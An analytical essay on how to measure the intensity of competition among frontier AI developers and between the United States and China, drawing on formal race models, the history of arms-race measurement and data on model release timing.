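# Measuring how hard AI developers and states are racing

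## What race intensity means and what a good measure of it must do

An AI race is a situation in which AI developers or states speed up or take less care because of what their rivals do or what they expect them to do. The developers are a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The main states are the United States and China. Many arguments about AI risk start from the claim that such a race is under way and makes everyone in it faster and less careful. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and the heads of several rival firms voiced support. One obstacle, as Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026),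 is that a firm may expect its competitors to keep going at full speed whatever it does itself.

How strong that pressure is remains an empirical question, and the remedy depends on the answer. An agreement among rivals can remove the pressure they put on each other to hurry, but it does much less to slow firms that hurry because the science is going well and customers are paying.

### Why a fast industry need not be a racing one

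The speed at which two roofing crews work doesn't show whether they are racing each other. Both might be working flat out to finish before rain on Friday, with neither aware of the other. If one crew stopped, the other would carry on at the same pace. If there were no rain coming but a landlord had promised his next contract to whichever crew finished first, they might work just as fast, but partly because each was watching the other's progress. They might also leave their safety harnesses in the van for that reason.

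Pace is how fast AI capabilities improve, whatever the cause. Race intensity is how far an actor's speed and care differ from what they would be without a close rival. Two roofing crews hurrying only because rain is coming have a high pace but low race intensity. If the roof is difficult and both crews are cutting corners to gain an hour on each other, race intensity is high even though they make slow progress.

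Definitions of racing in the literature tend to leave out a comparison with how a developer would behave without rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an essay on the contest to build artificial general intelligence, describes racing as involving a willingness to give up some safety for competitive advantage. This is a fair description of the behaviour, but it gives no baseline. A developer with no competitors would still skip some tests, because tests cost money and delay income, so only the extra safety it gives up because of a rival counts as racing.

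The economist Li Gan makes such a comparison in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models three labs that each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. In the model, racing labs spend half their computing power on this research and take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. The same progress takes 55 months if the prize goes to a lab at random, whatever the order of arrival, and 69 months if a common rule sets one research share for all three labs, chosen for their joint benefit.

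"Without the race" could therefore mean either of two cases, which differ by more than a year. The 55-month case removes the reward for beating a rival, but each lab still ignores the danger its speed imposes on the other two. The common rule removes both the reward and this neglect. The 55-month case matches race intensity more closely because it isolates the effect of the contest. Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario and then tuned the strength of the contest until the labs chose to race at that speed, so the figures illustrate how to define race intensity but do not estimate it.

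### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

In Gan's model, labs choose their speed while their safety effort stays fixed. An older and simpler model, which most later formal work on AI races cites, fixes each team's capability and lets the team choose its safety level. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling µ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its project then succeeds with probability s or ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

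Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The ceiling µ sets how much skill counts relative to risk-taking. When µ is small, a team can overtake more skilful competitors by dropping its precautions.

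Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. Suppose that all teams have settled on the same s and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is ε × se/µ. Against that, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that event it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. The teams stop cutting when gain and loss are equal, which gives

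s = µ / (e × n),

or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no team can do better by changing its choice alone.

When each team knows its own capability x but not the others', its safety is x / (en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, so the third-place team has no influence.

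The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following probabilities of disaster when µ = 1, which means that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest skill to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
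| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make things worse throughout the table. There is one exception outside it, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams can then help, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took large risks. Knowledge also makes things worse, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. The zero in the third row shows that counting competitors doesn't measure intensity, since two teams are competing there and each would rather win than lose, yet neither gives up any safety.

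Intensity is easy to measure in the model because the only drawback of safety there is that it lowers a team's chance of winning. A team with no rivals would therefore choose s = 1, so the whole shortfall, 1 − s, is due to rivals. For real developers, safety also takes staff, computing power and time, and nobody knows how much safety they would choose without rivals.

Some of the other quantities are easier for outsiders to observe than others. The number of teams looks easiest. The OECD, in *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. It also found that the number of developers whose models offered the best quality at some price rose from 2 to 8 in about three years. Gan's scenario has three labs. The choice of whom to count matters a great deal, because with µ and e at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the formula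 gives a disaster probability of 67 per cent for three teams, 88 per cent for eight and 98 per cent for 47. Capability is partly visible through tests of released models. There is also some outward evidence of safety, such as the time a developer allows for testing. Enmity is a state of mind, which outsiders can judge only by words and conduct. Even a developer may have only a rough idea of µ, the advantage it would gain by skimping on safety.

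### Why intensity has to be inferred

Race intensity is a hidden variable that analysts must infer from its effects, because nobody can observe OpenAI in a world without Anthropic and Google. More data on what developers do would not fully solve this problem, as a second run of Gan's model illustrates. The main run assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and the second assumes 25 per cent. In both, three labs spend half their computing power on capability research and take 18 months, so an observer would see no difference. Yet without the contest, the labs would spend 0.33 per cent on research in the more dangerous world and 5.2 per cent in the less dangerous one. How far the same conduct is from the no-race baseline therefore depends on a danger that no one can measure.

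An analyst cannot reliably infer race intensity from incentives alone, either. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from not at all to top speed, while safety knowledge advances at a steady, slower rate. They use "racing" to mean developing at top speed, whatever the reason. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Of their two basic patterns, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, and only holding back is an equilibrium when it is high. In the middle range both are equilibria, so an analyst who knew the profits, the danger and the firms' patience exactly would still not know which pattern the firms were following.

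Fudenberg and Koh let each firm see its rival's capability only after a fixed lag, to reflect the gap between firms' released and internal models. A firm that breaks a tacit truce can therefore work at top speed for the length of the lag before its rival finds out. If safety advances at half of top speed and the lag is six months, the firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. In the middle range of danger, provided the hazard stays below a ceiling, firms keep to the truce only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an embedded evaluator such as METR, an organisation that assesses frontier models.

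Outside analysts without such access wait at least as long as the rivals do. They see when a model is released, but not how long before that it was finished. If a developer cuts this delay from six months to three, its next model comes out three months earlier and the industry seems to accelerate, even though research has not sped up. The theoretical model also understates the problem because it assumes that a hidden AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody, whereas real companies can use a system internally before the public hears of it.

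Greater openness encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas knowledge raises the danger in *Racing to the Precipice*. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about whether competitors can retaliate. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and cannot respond to one another, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to take more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can retaliate, and knowledge makes that threat effective. Their model seems closer to the situation of companies that release several models a year. However, competitors would also see any published measure of how close the race is, so publishing it might change what it measures.

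### Four tests for an indicator

An indicator is something observable that analysts take as a sign of race intensity. A good indicator should be easy to observe, meaning that outsiders can get the figure regularly and from a source that cannot easily distort it. A company's own account of its safety budget may be truthful and still do poorly by this standard, because the company chooses what to count and when to publish.

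Validity is the harder requirement. A valid indicator changes when race intensity changes, and not when only other things change. Testing these two properties requires different evidence.

Evidence for the first half would show an actor changing course after its rival does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports this response in a laboratory game. Over repeated rounds, paired volunteers chose between a Safe move, worth one step, and an Unsafe move, worth one and a half steps, which also raised the player's own risk of a setback. Neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent nor the players' general taste for risk had a detectable effect on how often they chose Unsafe, so the hypotheses registered in advance were not supported. In a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the most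 robust predictor was the opponent's last move. The odds of an Unsafe reply were roughly 1.8 times as high after an Unsafe move as after a Safe one, other things equal. Falling behind also seemed to push people towards Unsafe play, though that result was significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis. Volunteers in a short game differ greatly from company boards, and they saw each move immediately, but real races can be examined for the same kind of evidence, a response that follows a rival's action. Scholars of arms races between states express this response as a reaction coefficient, the amount by which one side raises its effort for each unit of the other's.

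Validity also depends on what else moves the indicator. One obvious influence is technical opportunity, meaning how much progress a given effort yields because the science is ripe, and separating it from rivalry requires its own methods. Safety policy can also mislead. In Gan's model, when every lab must devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, the number of labs and the prize stay the same, but the labs raise the share they use for research from 50 to 75 per cent by diverting computing power from customers. Catastrophe risk falls from 75 to about 54 per cent. An analyst who tracked the share used for safety would report that the race had cooled, while one who tracked the research share would report that it had intensified.

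The last test is whether an indicator stays informative once developers know they are being judged by it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once pressure is put on it for control purposes (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. Suppose critics begin to rank developers by how many days they give outside testers. A developer could raise its count by handing over an unfinished model early. If the finished model differs little from that version, the count merely stops being informative, but if the developer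 also cuts the checks on the final version, the ranking has done harm.

New Zealand's hospitals offer a documented case of gaming a target. From 2009 the government required that 95 per cent of emergency patients leave the department within six hours, and the health ministry published each district's results quarterly. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) examined the recorded times at four hospitals. In 2009 there was hardly any bunching just before the limit. By 2012 the share of stays recorded as ending in the last quarter of an hour exceeded that of neighbouring intervals by about four percentage points at three hospitals and by more than eight at the fourth. Staff had stopped the clock early or moved patients to short-stay units. The target had first brought real improvements, and the gaming grew after those ran out. Tenbensel and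 colleagues argue that gaming was possible because nobody independently checked the times. An indicator of race intensity that relies on developers' own records has the same weakness, and looking for bunching just past a published threshold would be one way to detect gaming.

### Firms and states

People use "the AI race" for both the contest between companies and the contest between the United States and China. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also groups the two, as "AI developers or state-like actors" that compete by developing and deploying systems rapidly. This grouping is reasonable for ranking risks but causes trouble for measurement, because the two contests have different prizes and produce different evidence. A company wants customers and technical leadership, and it can bring forward a release or shorten a test. A government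 wants security and power as well as growth. It can fund data centres and restrict exports, and it sacrifices caution mostly by declining to make rules. Two American labs could race fiercely even without a foreign rival, and their release dates would not show how hard the Chinese government was racing.

The contests are connected. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It also notes that opponents of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground. But people who dislike regulation for other reasons also have a reason to mention a rival, so their argument does not by itself show that the rival changed the decision.

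Goodhart's law applies to governments too. Chatham House (2023), the London policy institute, reported that indexes ranking countries by their "readiness" or "capacity" for AI had become well established, and that many states had made rising in the rankings official policy, although the rankings rest on inconsistent proxies. Some of the indexes encouraged governments to treat AI policy as a race. States are easier to study in one respect, because many have published military budgets for decades, and scholars can use these long records to look for one government's response to another.

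## How arms races between states have been measured

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of an arms race reached a wide readership only in 1960, seven years after his death. Much of the later work on how strongly states respond to each other's weapons uses or criticizes his model.

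### Richardson's equations

The model follows the arms of two countries, x and y, over time:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation, dx/dt, is the rate at which the first country's arms are growing. The term ky means that the country builds faster the more arms its rival has, and k, the reaction coefficient, is the strength of that response. Richardson called the term −ax fatigue. Arms are expensive, so the more a country has, the harder it is to add more. He called g grievance, but it includes every motive that does not depend on the size of the rival's arsenal, such as old hostility and domestic ambition, and it is negative for a contented country. In the second equation, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g for the other country.

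Whether the build-up stops depends on the balance between reaction and fatigue. Suppose the second country acquires one extra unit of arms. The first country responds by adding k/a units, at which point fatigue cancels the extra reaction. The second country responds to each of those with l/b units, so the original unit leads to kl/ab more. If kl/ab is below 1, each round of responses is smaller than the last and both countries settle at a fixed level. The condition for stability is therefore ab > kl. If kl is larger than ab, the rounds get larger and the arsenals grow without limit. Richardson suggested that runaway growth could lead to war, though *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) notes that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead.

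If two countries have a = b = 0.5, k = l = 0.3 and g = h = 10, an extra unit of arms in one prompts a response from the other that adds 0.36 of a unit to the first, so the pair is stable. Growth stops when 0.3x − 0.5x + 10 = 0, which puts both countries at 50. Two other countries that ignore each other's arms (k = l = 0) but have larger needs of their own, such as long coasts to patrol (g = h = 25), also settle at 50, because their growth stops when 0.5x = 25.

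The level of arms does not show whether countries are racing. All four countries spend 50 units on defence, but if the first two stopped responding to each other, each would fall back to 20, so 30 of their 50 units come from the race. The coastal countries' spending would not change.

The history of the build-up may not reveal a race either. If two countries start at the same level and grow at the same rate, x always equals y, and the first equation simplifies to dx/dt = (k − a)x + g, which depends on k and a only through their difference. The racing countries, with k at 0.3 and a at 0.5, therefore follow the same path from zero to 50 as two countries with no reaction at all, a fatigue of 0.2 and the same g of 10, so no one could tell the two pairs apart even with a century of perfect data.

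The racing pair and the coastal pair can be told apart only when something disturbs one country and not the other, because the undisturbed country responds only if the two are racing. Suppose one of the racing countries acquires a new need, perhaps because of a rebellion, which raises its g from 10 to 15. It ends up at about 66, and its rival, whose own needs have not changed, climbs from 50 to about 59. If the same thing happens to one of the coastal countries and its g rises from 25 to 30, it ends up at 60 and its neighbour stays at 50.

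Richardson had no disturbance of this kind to work with. He tested the model on the military spending of the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914, found that spending had grown exponentially, and took this as support. Smith explains that this was weak support because runaway reaction is not the only thing that produces exponential growth. It can also come from processes inside each country, such as an arms industry that lobbies for larger orders every year, or from a common response to some third country. When different explanations predict the same data, economists call it an identification problem.

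Even good estimates of the coefficients would be open to interpretation. Richardson read a and b as fatigue, but Smith points out that they could instead represent bureaucratic inertia or the speed at which a country moves towards a level of arms it has already chosen. The grievance term, g, is also ambiguous. A government that arms out of settled hatred of its neighbour, regardless of what arms the neighbour has, would have a reaction coefficient of zero and a large g, even though it is arming because of a rival.

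Governments occasionally write down how they will react to rivals' arms. Before the First World War, British policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined, which is a reaction coefficient stated as a rule. Most governments have left no such rule, and some scholars doubt that reaction drives them. Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, held that research on the history of individual weapons systems had cast serious doubt on the action–reaction account, and that national armaments policy mostly followed its own internal demands. Richardson himself said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and did not claim that statesmen had to behave that way.

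### Deciding which build-ups were races

Political scientists who wanted to know whether arms races lead to war needed a list of arms races. To make one, they needed a rule for sorting hundreds of historical cases into races and non-races using published budgets.

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, proposed a rule for identifying arms races and applied it to 99 serious disputes between major powers. He fitted a smooth curve to each side's military spending and multiplied the two growth rates before the dispute. A high product was meant to identify pairs of countries that had both been arming fast. By this measure, a race had preceded 28 of the disputes, and 23 of those ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71. Wallace concluded that arms races were at the very least an early warning of escalation, and he discussed the implications for the debate at the time over SALT II,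 a treaty to limit American and Soviet nuclear weapons.

Erich Weede and other scholars challenged the result, partly because of how Wallace counted wars. He split each large war into pairs of opposing countries, so a war between two alliances of three members each would enter the data as nine wars. If both alliances had been arming, all nine would count as preceded by an arms race, although there had been only one crisis and one decision to fight. Most of Wallace's evidence came from the two world wars, split up in this way. He also counted the Soviet Union's entry into the war against Japan in 1945, when both countries had already been fighting others for years.

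Other critics objected to the index itself, which multiplies the two countries' growth rates in spending and so can be high because only one of them is very high. The product is 100 if both countries raise spending by 10 per cent a year, but also if one raises it by 25 per cent and the other by 4, which looks much more like one country arming alone. Other researchers also could not reproduce Wallace's coding, because he never published the underlying measure.

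Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, repeated the analysis using disputes among major powers between 1816 and 1970 from the Correlates of War project, a large academic database of wars and lesser conflicts. He replaced the product with a fixed threshold of growth that both sides had to pass. With a threshold of 8 per cent a year, for example, the pair growing at 10 and 10 would count as a race, but the pair growing at 25 and 4 would not. Most of the association between races and war disappeared. War followed 3 of 13 disputes with a race and 9 of 73 without one, a difference that would arise by chance about three times in ten.

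That did not settle the matter, partly because there were only 13 races. If one more had ended in war, the rate would have risen from 23 to 31 per cent. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to resolve the disagreement by testing combinations of the competing definitions of a race and the competing lists of disputes. She used Diehl's measure and another by Michael Horn, who had also criticised Wallace. The association between arming and war was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and removing the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. The table includes one of her combinations, which applies Diehl's measure to a much longer list of disputes between major powers.

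| Study | Disputes with a race that became wars | Disputes without a race that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, with Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the last row about three times in ten thousand. But the share of races that ended in war in that row is close to the share in Diehl's own data and less than a third of what Wallace found. Wallace was therefore probably right that arms races are associated with war, but he greatly overestimated the size of the association. His figure resulted from counting decisions that readers of the headline result would never have seen.

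The association may also no longer hold. In later work, which Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou review, Sample found that arms races between major powers were associated with war only before 1945. An indicator that worked for more than a century can evidently stop working when technology changes the stakes, and nuclear weapons are the obvious candidate for that change.

Wallace, Diehl and Sample all began with disputes and looked back to see whether an arms race had come before, which could bias their results whatever threshold they used. If some arms races frightened both sides into avoiding disputes altogether, those races would never enter the data, leaving only races in which deterrence had already failed. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, therefore identified races without reference to disputes. They took pairs of states that historians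 class as strategic rivals, from 1816 to 1993, and examined what followed when both states were arming. They found that races made both disputes and wars more likely, with no sign that they deterred either.

That is the best of these designs, but it cannot show that arming caused the disputes. Two governments that expect to fight will build weapons and also get into disputes, so the weapons may be a symptom rather than a cause. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, had called for research that would separate a direct effect of arms races from an indirect or spurious one. Gibler and colleagues used a statistical model meant to allow for underlying hostility, and the association remained. It is still debatable how well such a model can substitute for knowing what the governments were thinking.

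Many researchers responded by claiming less: they now use "mutual military build-up" when two countries' spending rises together, and reserve "arms race" for cases in which each side is known to be arming against the other. Nioutsikos and colleagues insist on this distinction because simultaneous growth can be a coincidence. A country may have several enemies, and a change in military technology can raise budgets in many countries at once. Even a carefully chosen threshold therefore can't show that a build-up is an arms race in this stricter sense.

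### Estimating the reaction

Economists tried to estimate the reaction coefficient, *k*, directly. In its simplest form, their method applies Richardson's first equation to yearly budgets. The change in one country's spending this year equals a constant, plus *k* times the rival's spending, minus *a* times the first country's own spending last year, plus an error term for everything left out. With enough years of budget data for both countries, standard statistical methods can estimate *k*. If it is clearly above zero, the first country appears to react to the second.

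An analyst can measure arms by spending, the logarithm of spending, its share of national income or a count of warheads. Comparing two countries' budgets requires an exchange rate, and the estimates can be sensitive to which one the analyst picks. The analyst also has to assume how long a country takes to respond, which might be one year or three. When an estimate of k comes out at zero, it is hard to know whether the country did not react or the analyst chose the wrong delay. A country's spending last year also predicts its spending this year so well that the rival's budget may explain little more. Smith warns that an analyst who is free to vary these choices can keep searching until the equation confirms what he or she already believed.

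Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, surveyed this work and found limited evidence of stable Richardson-type equations in the spending of individual pairs of countries. They argued that theory gives little reason to expect stability, and that the estimates mostly confirm that how strongly countries react to each other's spending changes over time. They also concluded that two countries can seldom be studied in isolation from the wider strategic setting. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, reported that even the Cold War, the best-known arms race, gives ambiguous results that depend heavily on the form of the equation.

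India and Pakistan are the usual exception. Between 1962 and 1997, their inflation-adjusted military budgets fitted a fairly stable pattern of action and reaction. The pattern seems to have broken down after 1997, at about the time both countries became openly nuclear powers. The rivalry presumably continued, but nuclear weapons may have changed what each side needed to match. If so, total spending was no longer the right thing to measure.

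The evidence for a race in the earlier period is also weaker than it looks. In 1994 the political scientist Ido Oren proposed a different model, based on the level of hostility between India and Pakistan, in which the apparent race disappears. If both budgets rise when relations worsen and level off when they improve, they will move together even though neither government is responding to the other's spending. The Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, reported in 2012 that studies of the two countries' spending had not agreed on whether a race existed. India also has to consider China, so part of any increase in its spending may have nothing to do with Pakistan.

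Studies disagree about whether Greece and Turkey have had an arms race, although their long record of hostility as neighbours should make them another easy case. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?*, found that the two countries' military budgets were linked over the long run, meaning they did not drift apart indefinitely, but not in the way Richardson described. Other researchers have counted build-ups between the two with coding rules like Diehl's. Nioutsikos and colleagues report that one group found build-ups in 1934–36 and 1975–78, while another found none in the two countries' entire history, which includes four wars.

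It also includes an episode that almost any historian would call a race. After the Greek navy defeated the Ottoman navy in the First Balkan War of 1912–13, the Ottoman government set out to acquire two dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the day. Greece ordered its own dreadnoughts, but they were due after the Ottoman ships. The Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, and his chief of staff, Ioannis Metaxas, began to seriously consider attacking before the Ottoman ships came into service. Then the First World War broke out and Britain seized the ships for its own fleet. Budget figures might show the Greek order, but not the plan for a preventive war, which was the most dangerous part of the reaction. Historians found that plan only because they could study what the leaders had discussed.

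Because data on any one pair of countries are scarce, some economists have pooled data from many countries. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith used military spending for 136 countries from 1988 to 2003 to test whether a country spends a larger share of its income on arms when its rivals spend more. The estimated effect of rivals' spending was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they left out most members of the two Cold War alliances, they found a clear effect from the total spending of all the countries that affect a state's security, including friendly neighbours. One explanation they suggest is imitation, in which governments buy the latest equipment because their neighbours have it, whether or not they feel threatened. A weakness of pooling is that the usual methods assume that every country reacts with the same strength, or at least that the differences average out.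 In an earlier paper, *The Demand for Military Expenditure in Developing Countries* (2007), the same three economists questioned whether it was meaningful to speak of an arms race in such data.

### The missile gap

Everything so far assumes that each government knows what arms the other has. In Richardson's equations, the first country responds to y, its rival's actual arms, but real governments respond to an estimate that can be far off.

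In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. Over the next few years, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have several hundred intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, far more than the United States expected to have. Newspapers and politicians called the difference the missile gap, and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961 the official estimate, which now drew on photographs from the first spy satellites, had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers. Later accounts put the true number at about four, fewer than the United States had.

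The numbers used earlier show how such an error distorts measurement. Suppose a country has k = 0.3, a = 0.5 and g = 10, and its rival holds steady at 20 units of arms. If the country knows this, it settles at 32. If its intelligence service reports 100, it builds up to 80. A historian who later learns the true figure of 20 and tries to explain the 80 will wrongly conclude either that the reaction coefficient was 1.5, five times its real value, or that the country was arming for domestic reasons. Measuring the reaction properly requires knowing what the government believed at the time.

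A state that responds to an imaginary lead is still racing, but the mistake explains only part of the American build-up. The Kennedy administration expanded its missile programmes in the spring of 1961, after its own defence secretary had told reporters that he saw no gap, and the United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles over the following years. Campaign promises and the air force's own plans probably account for some of that. The error accelerated the build-up, and other motives then helped to sustain it. Historians therefore face the same problem of separating reaction from internal momentum that Richardson faced in the figures for 1908–14.

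AI developers and governments also have to guess what their rivals have. A developer that wrongly believes a competitor is about to release something much better may cut its own testing short. That decision would look unprovoked if judged only by what the competitor actually had.

### Carrying the methods over to AI

The dispute between Wallace and his critics shows that any count of AI races will depend heavily on its coding rules. Suppose five companies release new models in the same month. That could be coded as one cluster or as ten pairs of competitors, and a study that counts pairs will seem to have ten times as much evidence. Analysts must also decide what pace counts as fast, and whether one company's speedup counts when the others keep their usual pace. An analyst who fixes these rules before looking at the data, and then reports the results under other reasonable rules, as Sample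 did, will deserve more trust than one who presents a single index.

If every developer's spending doubles in a year, that by itself is little evidence that they are reacting to each other, because spending can grow for other reasons. The worked example suggests a better test, which is to find an event that directly affects only one developer, such as a sudden injection of money or an unexpected breakthrough, and see whether the others speed up. If they do, and nothing in their own position has changed, that is evidence of reaction. The evidence is weaker if the breakthrough also taught them something they could use, a problem that economists who study research races between firms have had to deal with.

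Rivalry needs separate evidence. Gibler and colleagues took their rivals from a list based on scholars' judgements of whom each government regarded as an enemy. Nioutsikos and colleagues think this measure is too coarse, because Greece and Turkey have counted as rivals continuously since the 1950s while their build-ups have come and gone, so rivalry alone cannot explain the timing. They propose first using quantitative work to find periods when both countries' spending grew faster than was normal for that phase of their relationship, then having historians search the records of those periods for motives. The same approach would suit AI. Figures can show when a company departed from its usual schedule, and documents or testimony may show whether it did so because of a rival.

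Other parts of the method are hard to apply to AI. Sample could draw on 257 disputes between major powers, but AI has only two leading states and a few companies at the frontier, so statistical tests will rarely be able to distinguish a real pattern from chance. The records are also short. The evidence for India and Pakistan covered 36 years of budgets, while the current contest between AI companies is usually dated from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which gives fewer than 16 quarters of data. If two states' reaction coefficients can shift within a few decades, there is no reason to assume that young companies' coefficients stay constant for four years.

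Most of a military budget pays for the means to fight. Spending on AI is much harder to interpret, because the same data centre can be used to train a model meant to overtake a competitor and to serve paying customers, and a rise in capital spending may reflect either. Government use of AI raises a similar problem, since the systems that serve an army may have begun as commercial products. Counting only military AI projects would therefore miss much of the competition between the United States and China, while counting all AI investment would include a great deal that is unrelated to it.

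Richardson's arms race model has two players of the same kind, whereas in AI, companies and states are racing at once. An American lab that speeds up after a Chinese release might be protecting its market or responding to pressure from officials in Washington. A model with one variable for each side cannot separate these motives. Companies also buy from each other, share investors and hire each other's staff, so a rival's progress can help them.

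Companies are easier to study than states in one respect, because their announcements of new models, and their competitors' next announcements, have exact dates. A defence budget normally appears once a year, so it can't show a reaction that takes three months.

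## The timing of frontier model releases

Model release dates are public, so they are among the easiest indicators to observe, but they are harder to interpret. People who say that developers are releasing models faster may mean that one developer is waiting less time between its own releases, that less time passes between record-setting models, that each developer keeps the lead for less time, or that rivals' releases cluster together.

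These measures can produce very different results. If OpenAI released a slightly better model every month for a year and no rival caught up, OpenAI would set a new record every month, but its lead would last the whole year.

### Gaps between one developer's releases

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 877 days later. Over the next 259 days it released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, an average gap of 52 days. Most of this apparent seventeenfold speedup comes from how OpenAI named its models. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 it also released GPT-4o, o1 and o3, each stronger than the one before.

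The later versions were also small steps. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's models gained about 10 points a year on this index between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and about 12 a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.

Counting only the models that improve on a developer's earlier results removes part of this problem. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* to get a realistic interval between published scores for a simulation of the market for AI evaluations, not to measure racing. They took results for eight developers on 20 benchmarks from Epoch AI's archive, after dropping four other benchmarks, mostly because constant resubmissions obscured the real releases. For each developer and benchmark, they averaged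 the gaps between the dates on which the developer beat its own best score. A developer that scored 50 in January, 48 in March, 55 in April and 60 in July would have an average gap of three months, because its March model does not count.

| Developer | Median gap (months) | Mean gap (months) | Benchmarks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.57 | 4.39 | 17 |
| Anthropic | 2.88 | 3.08 | 17 |
| xAI | 3.03 | 2.94 | 8 |
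| Google | 3.58 | 3.86 | 17 |
| Meta | 4.75 | 5.21 | 9 |

OpenAI is the fastest of the five by the median but only fourth by the mean, presumably because a few of its gaps were very long. Meta's figure is based on about half as many benchmarks as Google's. Dave and colleagues also give each developer a single figure for the whole period from 2023 to 2026. This is a larger limitation for the study of racing, because the estimates cannot show whether any developer sped up, let alone whether a rival caused it to.

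### Records and leads

GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026, which stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times", which sounds as if one company overtook another 17 times.

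In the scores and release dates that Epoch AI published with its analysis, a new model took the record on 16 dates. On eight of those, OpenAI beat its own earlier model, and on the other eight the lead passed from one developer to another. The seventeenth record-setting model may be Claude Opus 4.6, which beat the old record on 5 February 2026 but scored below GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released the same day. Counting that day as two more changes of leader would bring the total to ten, and counting a disputed record for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would bring it to eleven.

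The table shows how much the choice of rule matters over the 838 days from Claude 3 Opus to the latest release in the data, on 16 June 2026.

| What counts as a change | Changes | Days per change |
|---|---|---|
| A new record | 16 | 52 |
| A new record by at least two points | 10 | 84 |
| A new developer in the lead | 8 | 105 |
| A new developer in the lead by at least two points | 4 | 210 |
| A new country in the lead | 0 | – |

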